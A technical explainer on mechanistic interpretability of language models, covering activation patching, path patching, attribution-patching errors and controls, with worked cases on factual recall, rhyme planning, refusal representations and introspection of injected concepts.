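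Full states can sometimes show that a difference between runs arrived through attention. Suppose two runs of the same model have identical final-position states after layer 24 but different ones after layer 25. The attention outputs in layer 25 must differ, because otherwise the MLP would receive identical inputs and produce identical outputs. In practice, an exact match this late is unlikely, since a changed prompt usually affects the final position from the first attention block onwards.

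The last layer is a genuine exception to the rule that a record cannot give total effects. If the record contains the final state h_L and the last MLP's write m_L, the readout weights are enough to calculate what the model would output without that write:

logits without the last MLP = W_U · Norm(h_L − m_L)

For the last attention block in a sequential model, researchers also need to rerun the last MLP on the state without the attention write. They can do this with only the record and the weights, because no later attention block reads from other positions. But seven more layers follow the rise at layer 25, and their attention blocks use keys and values from positions the record does not cover.

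## What the final position misses about other positions

If an MLP computes a value at another token and a late attention block copies it to the final position fifteen layers later, even a complete record of the final position shows that the value arrived but not how it was computed.

### How a value reaches the final position

Suppose that a head in layer 25 reads from "Tower" while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". Leaving out normalisation, the head adds this vector at "in":

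write = α · W_O W_V · h_24(Tower)

As before, α is the attention weight and W_O is the head's output matrix. The matrix W_V produces the value vector from h_24(Tower), the state at "Tower" after layer 24. That state is a sum and the matrices are linear, so the head's write splits into one term for the embedding at "Tower" and one for each earlier write there. If the MLP in layer 8 wrote m_8 at "Tower", it contributes α · W_O W_V · m_8 to the head's write at "in".

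Suppose α is 0.5 and the matrices turn the state at "Tower" into a vector that favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 6 logits. The head then raises the logit difference at "in" by 3. The MLP in layer 8 may have supplied 5 of the 6 logits, or an attention block in layer 12 may have supplied the same vector by reading from "Eiffel". If nothing else reads from "Tower" before layer 25, every state, write and lens reading at "in" is the same in both cases. The record correctly shows a direct effect of 3 for layer 25's attention, but removing the layer-8 write would eliminate most of that effect in the first case and none of it in the second.

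Saving the attention weights as well would narrow the search to "Tower", but it would not identify the layer or component there. The state at "Tower" may in turn depend on other positions.

### Texas at two tokens

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found both steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the model's internal features for Texas with those for California made it answer "Sacramento".

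Zahedi and colleagues tested the same question on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it to find the token at which the model uses "Texas". They wrote 46 questions about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, for which the intermediate step is a country. The experiments use only the questions the model answered correctly, 25 about US cities and 30 about cities elsewhere.

With the J-lens, the state's name was among the top five words at the city token from a median of layer 7. At the last token, "is", the state became readable at a median of layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. A researcher who looked only at the last token would see "Texas" and then "Austin", and might reasonably conclude that the model performs the second step there, between those layers.

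To test this, Zahedi and colleagues ran the same question about Oakland and copied one state at a time from that run into the Dallas run:

| Copied state | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| At the city token | Changes the answer | No effect |
| At the last token | No effect | Changes the answer |

"Dallas" is directly before "is", so no other token could have relayed the information. A copy at "Dallas" after layer 24 can still affect what layer 25 reads, but a copy after layer 25 cannot. The attention block in layer 25 therefore made the decisive transfer, though earlier blocks may have moved some of the information without changing the top answer.

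The layer at which information moves to the final position depends on the task. In one-step prompts that name a country and ask for its capital, replacing the model's state for Russia with its state for Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21 and had no effect from layer 22 on.

Copying a whole state also copies everything else the model computed there, so Zahedi and colleagues then changed only the intermediate step. They removed the part of the state along the J-lens direction for "Texas" and added four times as much along the direction for "California". The table gives the share of pairs where the model answered with the new capital, at the best layer.

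| Swap | US questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| City, at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

At the city token, swapping the state produced the new capital as often as copying the whole cell of the grid did, and more often than swapping the city did. This suggests that later computation mainly uses the state. Random changes never produced the new capital.

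The world questions give another reason to distrust the order in which words become readable in the final column. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country, as it would if the model had memorised a shortcut from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of the answers. The model may still have such a shortcut, because the swap adds the new country at four times the strength of the old one, which could overpower the shortcut.

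### Why the readable word was not the one used

In the Dallas question, "Texas" was readable at "is" after layer 23, but replacing the entire state at "is" after layer 23 or 24 left the answer unchanged. The information about Texas at "is" by then had too little influence to decide the answer, because layer 25 read from "Dallas" again.

The evidence from layer 25 onwards is less direct. Copying the whole state at "is" changes the answer, so that state contains what decides between the capitals. Swapping only the state's name there usually does not, so the deciding information must lie mostly outside the directions that the swap changed. This could happen in two ways:

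- The attention heads in layer 25 may already convert Texas into Austin as they read from "Dallas", in a form the lens cannot yet decode. The word "Texas" would then be a by-product of the transfer.
- Later layers may look up the capital at "is", but from information about Texas that the J-lens direction does not capture.

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token. The swaps support this for the readable word but do not show which component performs the lookup. In the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California", so the later layers used the new word as a candidate for output and did not look up its capital. Most of the model's ordinary errors also give the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for a question about Tampa.

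All of this comes from one small model, one prompt format and questions the model answered correctly. The lookup could happen in a different place for questions it got wrong.

At the final position, only the last state, h_L, has to contain everything the model needs for the next token, because the readout uses nothing else. Earlier states at that position can lack relevant information. After layer 24, for example, the state at "is" did not yet contain what decided Gemma's answer.

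Although h_L is sufficient to determine the model's next-token distribution, it doesn't show where its contents came from. Suppose the model had answered "Sacramento" to the Dallas question. It could have linked Dallas to California at the city token, read from the wrong token, or received the right information and converted it wrongly. h_L would favour "Sacramento" in all three cases, but each would need a different fix.

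### How researchers traced factual recall

Researchers knew that the subject's position was important well before the two-hop experiment. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They used a form of activation patching, which they called causal tracing, that adds random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of using a second prompt.

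Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP writes at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention writes recovered up to 1.6. Restoring late states at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect, which Meng and colleagues considered unsurprising because the prediction comes directly afterwards. Attention was more important than the MLPs at that token. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

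Causal tracing shows where a restored vector can bring the answer back. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied when information moves to the last position. They blocked that position from attending to chosen tokens in chosen layers by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. If the probability of the answer then falls, the last position needed something from those tokens in those layers.

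Information can also pass between two positions before the blocked layer. To reduce this, Geva and colleagues applied the block to nine neighbouring layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. For about 1,200 facts per model, blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% in relative terms. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation (for example, "is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45% in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and then use it to obtain the right property of the subject.

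Geva and colleagues also examined what the attention blocks write at the last position. When they applied the unembedding to these writes, at least one had the model's eventual answer as its top word in 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state at that point, so the attention blocks do more than copy a word that is already prominent. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own matrices map one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

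These results make it plausible that Gemma's heads convert Texas into Austin during the transfer. But the ranks come from the logit lens, which may underestimate how prominent the answer was in the subject's state.

### What later work revised

Meng and colleagues had described attention as copying information, but Geva and colleagues found that attention heads also store some of the associations. They confirmed the role of the MLPs but placed much of it in earlier layers. Cancelling early MLP writes at the subject's last token removed about 88% of the subject-related words from that token's lens reading at a later layer, while cancelling attention writes removed less than 30%.

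The timing also varies between models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) blocked attention in three multilingual models and again found that the subject's information reaches the last token mainly in later layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) instead gives one range, layers 10 to 20, for both the subject and the relation, in English and in other languages.

Early MLPs may not play the same role in every model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing with 100 facts per model. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the subject's last token had large effects, as expected. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at that token had a larger effect than restoring early MLP outputs.

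Choe and colleagues' tests did not all agree. When they kept those attention writes at their corrupted values while restoring other states, the result barely changed, which suggests that the writes mattered little. They attribute this to a weakness of the test. They then set the writes of five layers at a time to zero, and the results again favoured attention. The evidence for a different mechanism in Qwen is therefore reasonable but not conclusive. In either account, the relevant component acts at the subject's last token, which a final-position record leaves out.

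Edits can also work outside the layers where tracing locates a fact. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing weights in other layers.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The choice of position can also change the conclusion about whether a model recognised a harmful request. Chat templates add tokens after the user's last word, so the last token of the prompt belongs to the template. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the end of the user's text with the end of the prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

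Zhao and colleagues calculated two average states, one for harmful requests that a model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal always occur together in these two groups, so comparing them cannot separate the two properties. The researchers therefore checked which average was closer to the states from harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. These states mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, but they grouped by whether the model refused at the last token of the prompt.

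When a model accepts a harmful request, it has often still recognised the harm. A researcher who looked only at the final position could miss this, because the request resembles a harmless one there. The table shows how often a classifier based on the states at the end of the user's request judged these mismatched cases correctly.

| Type of request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
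| Harmful but accepted | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

The separation is very clear in Llama 2. In Qwen2, the classifier missed almost half of the accepted harmful requests, but it flagged only about 8% of the refused harmless ones, so the states there still contain considerable information about harm. Qwen2 may have failed to detect the harm in the requests the classifier missed, or the classifier's threshold may have been poorly chosen.

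Zhao and colleagues also tested the distinction by intervention. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction from the earlier position tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction from the final position generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have changed the answer too. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests at the final position may therefore mostly be detecting the coming refusal.

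### A rhyme planned at the line break

When a model writes a rhyming couplet, the final position of the prompt can contain a plan for a much later token. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and added a feature for "green" at the line break, the last word of the second line changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, adding a planned word at the line break made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

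The line break is the last token of this prompt, so a final-position record would include the state that contains the plan. But the logits at that position predict "His". The model predicts "rabbit" at "starving", six words later. A record taken at "starving" would show "rabbit" becoming the top prediction, but not that an intervention at the line break could have changed that prediction.

However, decoding the rhyme at the line break is not enough to show that the model has planned it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at the tokens that followed. Ma and Rui then replaced the states at one position, in all layers, with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different sound. The table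 gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the first line's rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that its dependence shifted from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. The Qwen and Llama models continued to depend on the original rhyme word while writing the second line. In those models, a probe on the final position of the prompt would find the rhyme, even though the information at that position has almost no influence on the second line.

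Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 67% and 1 or 2% is too large for this to matter much. A second method, which added average differences between rhymes to the states, gave the same pattern. *What's the plan?* (2026) had used that method too, and Ma and Rui say it found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters depend on the rhyme word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

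### Only the first output token

When a model writes a 300-token answer, the final position of the prompt directly predicts only the first token. The positions that predict the other 299 can attend to the end of the prompt, as Gemma-3-27B does when it rhymes, but they can also attend to every other prompt token and to the answer tokens already written.

The first token may reveal something about what follows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes models with an internal feature for "accountant" that makes them write "an" instead of "a". But many behaviours of interest, such as a wrong result at the end of a calculation, depend on choices the model makes much later.

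Zahedi and colleagues examined this for answers that Gemma-3-4B-it reached by writing out its reasoning. They searched every position before the first reasoning token and counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer. The table covers 258 questions the model answered correctly. A range means the two lenses gave different figures.

| Type of question | Final answer readable before the reasoning |
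|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89–92% |
| Combining two facts | 39–43% |
| Following several steps | 53–63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5–7% |

For the first three types, a plausible wrong answer was readable at most 5% of the time. For the ordering puzzles, it was readable 16–20% of the time, more often than the right answer. The model therefore seems to work out the order while writing, and a record that ends with the prompt would not include that computation. For the other types, the lenses show only that the answer was readable. Zahedi and colleagues did not edit the states before the reasoning, so they can't rule out that the model recomputed the answer from the steps it wrote.

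## Experiments that would localise a component

In the 32-layer record, the logit difference rises at layer 25, but the record doesn't show which block caused the rise or where that block got its information. With the model's weights and the original prompt, a researcher can find out by rerunning the model and changing its internal vectors. Each experiment below narrows the search for the next.

### Fix the behaviour

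The researcher first reduces the behaviour to a choice between two tokens at one position. If a long answer goes wrong at its fortieth token, the first 39 can become part of the prompt, so that the model predicts the wrong token at the final position. Han and colleagues studied only the answer token of worked solutions, and acknowledge that the changed wording may also have affected earlier steps.

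Patching then needs a second prompt with a different answer and the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" may fail this test, since "Colosseum" alone takes four tokens in some models. The choice of prompts also determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give these examples:

| First prompt | Second prompt | What patching can locate |
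|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | Processing of the landmark and recall of its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | What selects the property to recall |

Patching between two prompts doesn't reveal components that behave the same way on both. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

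Using noise instead of a second prompt, as Meng and colleagues did, can give a different result. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with 145 matched pairs of prompts, the clear peak in the effect of MLPs around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a head that normally helps detect a repeated name seemed to harm performance under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They recommend matched prompts but do not dismiss results obtained with noise.

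The logit difference should also vary clearly between the two prompts. If the gap between them is only 0.1 logits, a chance shift of 0.1 looks like full restoration. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.5.

So far, the researcher can claim only that the model's preference differs by a certain number of logits between these kinds of prompt.

### Save the whole grid

The next step is to rerun both prompts and save the residual state, the attention write and the MLP write at every layer and position. With 32 layers and 20 positions, that is 1,920 vectors per prompt. If each vector has 4,096 two-byte numbers, they take up about 16 MB, compared with less than 1 MB for the final position alone.

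Before any patching, it is worth checking that the embedding and the writes at each position add up to the last residual state there, and that the logits match those in the original record. If the logits differ, the rerun may not reproduce the behaviour in question.

Comparing the two grids shows where the runs differ, but not which differences affect the answer. The causal mask makes all states before the first changed token identical, so if the eighth token is the first to differ, the first seven columns need no patching.

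### Patch the states in both directions

Patching each state in the 32 × 20 grid separately takes 640 runs per prompt pair to test which clean states are sufficient (restoring) and another 640 to test which are necessary (breaking).

Suppose restoring the state at "Tower" brings back "Paris" at layers 10 to 24 but has no effect from layer 25 on, while restoring the state at "in", the final position, works only from layer 25. The information that decides the answer then reaches the final position in layer 25. The column for "is", the token between "Tower" and "in", shows whether the information could have passed through that position. The researcher can now name the layer and position where the change occurs, but not the component.

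The two directions can disagree, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Heimersheim and Nanda trace such disagreements to how a component combines its inputs, here A and B:

| How the component uses A and B | Restoring only A | Breaking only A |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | The answer is lost |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No effect |
| It adds their contributions | Partial effect | Partial effect |

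A researcher would miss both inputs in the first case by only restoring, and both in the second by only breaking, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two.

A patch that merely damages the computation can also change which of two answers ranks higher. *Test, then Route* (2026) therefore counts a change of answer only if the two candidate answers together have a probability of at least 0.30. However, it patches only the last token, so its sweep cannot show which other token the information came from.

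### Patch attention and MLP writes separately

To find which block made the change, the researcher patches attention writes and MLP writes separately. Doing this for the whole grid would take 1,280 more runs in one direction, but the researcher can start with the cells where the state becomes sufficient. If that happens over layers 6 to 10 at "Tower" and at layer 25 at "in", testing those six cells takes 12 runs, one for each of the two writes per cell.

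If restoring the attention write in layer 25 gives a score of 0.7 and restoring the MLP write gives 0.1, the researcher can claim that this attention write has the larger total effect on these prompts. If no single block has much effect, several may be acting together. Zhang and Nanda found that patching five neighbouring MLPs jointly gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of patching each one separately. Such a result supports a claim about the five MLPs as a group, but not about the middle one alone.

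### Trace the route from one component to another

The attention block in layer 25 may contain 32 heads, which the researcher can patch one at a time. If one head accounts for most of the effect, the researcher can block its attention from "in" to "Tower", as Geva and colleagues did for whole layers, to test whether the effect depends on the head reading from that token. This test does not show which earlier component wrote the information the head reads there.

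Path patching can answer this, because it changes a component's write only as one chosen later component receives it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the method with a model of two blocks, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. If each occurrence gets its own label, the output becomes

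x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Setting only x₃ to its value from the other prompt changes what the second block receives from the first and leaves the other routes alone. Suppose that f₀ returns its input unchanged, f₁ doubles its input, and x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Route that receives the corrupted input | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| First block directly to the output (x₁) | 5 |
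| First block through the second block (x₃) | 4 |
| Both of these routes | 3 |

An ordinary patch of the first block's write gives only the total effect in the last row, a drop of 3. Path patching splits that drop into 1 from the direct route and 2 from the route through the second block. In the Eiffel Tower example, the researcher could patch the layer-8 MLP's write at "Tower" only in the input to the head in layer 25. If the logit difference changes substantially, that MLP influences the answer through that head's input.

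Path patching can also test whether a proposed circuit is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. According to this explanation, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses the marks to find what followed the current token last time. They kept the routes in this explanation intact, gave every other route to the induction heads input from unrelated text, and calculated

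proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss / average change when no route is kept)

The simple explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect. Letting other first-layer heads also pass on information, mainly about the token at their own position, raised the figure to 48.6%. The test is strict because it averages absolute changes in loss, so an increase on one token cannot cancel a decrease on another. Even so, a circuit whose components all matter can leave out about half of what the model does.

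### Freeze later components, then the scale

The patches so far measure the head's total effect. The researcher then repeats the patch with all later components held at their original outputs, and once more with the scale σ in the final normalisation frozen as well. The results might look like this:

| What the model recomputes after the patch | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All later blocks and the readout | 2.0 |
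| Only the readout, including σ | 1.2 |
| The readout with σ frozen | 0.9 |

The head's write contributes 0.9 logits directly, the change in σ adds 0.3, and the later blocks add 0.8. The later blocks' contribution may also include effects of scale, which the researcher could separate by freezing those blocks' normalisations.

If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later components are counteracting the change, as in self-repair. Letting them respond one at a time can show which ones. The researcher can then tell whether the head writes the preference itself or mainly causes later components to write it.

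### Cheaper estimates from gradients

States and writes together need 1,920 runs per prompt pair in one direction, so testing 100 pairs in both directions takes 384,000 runs. Smaller components need far more. With 32 heads per layer, there are 20,480 combinations of head and position, and with 10,000 neurons per MLP, there are 6.4 million combinations of neuron and position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such combinations for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt.

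Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If M is the logit difference, v an internal vector and v' its replacement, the estimate is

estimated effect = ∇M · (v' − v)

The gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes with each coordinate of v. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components the researcher tests. It assumes that M changes at a constant rate from v to v'.

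Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which this assumption hides important components. One occurs when attention weights are close to 0 or 1, where the softmax is almost flat. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and its score for the first is higher by 8, so the weight on the first is 0.9997. If the patch lowers that score by 10, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. Recomputing the softmax before applying the gradient removes this error and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

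The other problem arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error that changes the indirect effect to −4.95 reduces the estimated total to 0.05. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time. They then use real patches to check the components with the largest estimates.

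Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, and the curvature of the patched component itself predicted the error poorly.

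One proposed correction uses the second derivative, which captures how the gradient changes along the patch. It can also take several smaller steps. In the name task below, the model must complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
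| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |

The correction works well for names in two of these models, but a single correction more than doubles the error in Pythia-410M. It barely helps for facts. The second prompt in the facts task contained a random token at one position, so the errors may differ for carefully matched facts.

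The errors matter most for components near the cut-off. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by gradient estimate, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Gradient estimates are therefore useful for deciding what to patch first, but a low estimate is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

### Controls

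A large patching effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from the information in the patch. Several controls help distinguish the two:

- *A random edit of equal size.* The researcher adds a random vector as long as the difference between the two saved vectors. If this has a similar effect, the direction of the original change was not important.
- *The wrong place.* A patch at an unrelated token, or in randomly chosen heads of the same layers, should have less effect.
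- *The same answer.* Inserting a vector from another prompt with the same answer should leave the preference roughly unchanged.
- *The same run.* Inserting a run's own vector should reproduce its logits, and any difference indicates an error in the code.

Replacing a vector with zeros is a poor substitute for a matched patch, because a component may never output zero in normal use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from other prompts for this reason, and cites an argument that both zeros and averages take the model too far from states it could reach. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their zeroing tests may not reflect the model's natural causal structure.

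Researchers should also measure the component's effect on prompts they did not use to choose it. If 1% of 1,920 patches look important by chance, about 19 will be false leads, and the largest measured effect may be due to chance. Confidence intervals should come from resampling prompt pairs, because patches of the same pair are not independent observations.

### A worked case: reports of injected concepts

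In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) went from final-position measurements to interventions on individual heads. They showed a model ten numbered words and, on some trials, added a "concept vector" to the state at one of them. This vector was the model's state for "Tell me about" followed by a concept, minus the average state for many other words. The model had to name the altered word's number or answer "none". Because the text was the same with and without the injection, the model could determine the right answer only from the internal change.

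The answer was read from the logits for the first output token. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B named the right word in 54% of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. The concepts came from a pool selected because the models could locate them well, so these rates do not apply to concepts in general.

The first measurements used only states at the final position. In the middle layers, trials in which the model would name a word began to separate from trials in which it would answer "none". Later, between two neighbouring layers, the states formed clusters according to which word had received the injection. This happened at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. These results suggested which layers to examine, but did not show that any component in them affected the answer.

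Zou and colleagues searched the middle layers for 32 "gate heads" that control whether the model reports an injection. When they replaced these heads' outputs in injected runs with outputs from runs without an injection, the model answered "none" much more often. The reverse patch made the model name a word more often when nothing had been injected.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
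| "None" in injected runs | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| The same, with clean gate outputs | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| A word named in clean runs | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| The same, with injected gate outputs | 42% | 69% | 63% |

To find what determines which word the model names, they patched each head separately. The largest effects came from one or two heads in the layer where the clusters appeared, which they call router heads. They then forced these heads to attend only to the token after a different word. Qwen named that word in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. They named the word that had received the injection in 2%, 4% and 28% of trials, respectively. When Gemma's labels were ordered digits, the injected word was still the more common answer. The router heads therefore have strong control over the answer in Qwen and Llama, but only partial control in Gemma.

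The controls are good. Random vectors of the same length almost never led Qwen or Gemma to the right word, but they did so in 7% of trials with Llama. The chosen gate heads had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. Zou and colleagues selected the heads using ordered digits as labels, then tested them on new concepts and words, using letters and number words as well as digits for labels.

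The width of a confidence interval can depend heavily on the unit of resampling. In one experiment, Qwen's answer followed the router heads in 38.0% of trials. Treating the 1.62 million trials as independent gives an interval of 37.9% to 38.1%. Resampling the ten injection positions gives 32.3% to 42.6%, which is a better estimate of how much the result might vary.

Zou and colleagues patched heads only at the final position and did not study the MLPs. After an injection, the router heads attended more to the token following the altered word than to the word itself. Some earlier attention head probably carried information about the injection to that next token, but a patch at the final position cannot identify that head. The evidence supports the claim that some heads influence the report at the final position, but it does not fully explain how the model detects the injection.

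### What successful patches can still get wrong

Even a patch with values from a real prompt can create a combination of states that no prompt produces, because the inserted state comes from one run and the states around it come from another. Matched prompts reduce this problem by keeping most of the surrounding information the same, and the random-edit control helps detect general damage.

Patching only part of a vector requires another check. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when a researcher replaces only a vector's component along a chosen direction. Suppose a vector is (1, 0) when the answer is "Paris" and (−1, 0) when it is "Rome". Suppose also that later layers ignore the first coordinate but would favour "Paris" if the second were positive.

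Copying the whole "Paris" vector into the "Rome" run has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model now favours "Paris", although the second coordinate is 0 in both original runs. The patch has activated a mechanism that neither prompt uses. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the result with a patch of the whole vector, or by checking whether the new coordinates fall within the range seen in ordinary runs.

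More than one circuit can also fit the same behaviour. If three components contribute 3, 3 and −3 to a logit difference, the total is 3. A circuit containing only the first component reproduces that total, and so does one containing only the second, although the two circuits share no components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such negative components as an unsolved problem for judging circuits. They also point out that researchers usually test whether a circuit is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest one.

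The search method can affect which circuit a researcher finds. Méloux and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Wang, found that gradient-based searches were unstable when the prompts or settings changed. In the introspection study, the set of heads selected for producing reports and the set selected for suppressing them shared only 16 to 18 of 32 heads. The two searches had different objectives, so the partial overlap does not prove that either set is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat one set as the only gate.

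A circuit should also specify token positions. Zhang and Nanda patched each head at all positions together in their name task, which shows that the head matters but not at which positions. If a head contributes 2 logits at one token and −2 at another, patching both together may have almost no effect. Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem when the same position holds different words in different prompts. To address this, Datta and colleagues grouped positions into those before, at and after the target word. This keeps the roles aligned across prompts but may hide differences between tokens within a group.

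A successful patch at some location does not show that the model can be repaired there. Patching reversed most of the Llama-3 failures that Han and colleagues tested, but fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 corrected only 11.3% of that model's failures, and adding average correction vectors corrected 12.2%. Patching can use the state from a correct run for each problem, which a repair would not have.

### Without access to the weights

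A researcher who can only send prompts to a model can still do the first step. If the provider returns log-probabilities, the difference between two of them equals the logit difference, because the log-softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits. If the provider returns only text, the researcher can estimate the difference by sampling repeatedly at temperature 1. For example, 900 answers of "Paris" and 100 of "Rome" imply a difference of about ln(9), or 2.2.

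Matched prompts can show which words the behaviour depends on, and whether it persists when the language, word order or wording changes. This localises the cause within the prompt, but any component that processes those words could still be responsible.

A final-position record from the provider would also give the researcher whatever lens readings or states it contains. With states from enough prompts, the researcher could train a probe, but patching requires someone to rerun the model. The provider could run patches that the researcher specifies in advance and return only the resulting logits, without releasing the weights.

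Researchers can also run the full sequence on an open model with the same behaviour, but the result is only a hypothesis about the closed model. Han and colleagues' patching test gave very different results in three models of similar size that failed on the same kinds of rewording.
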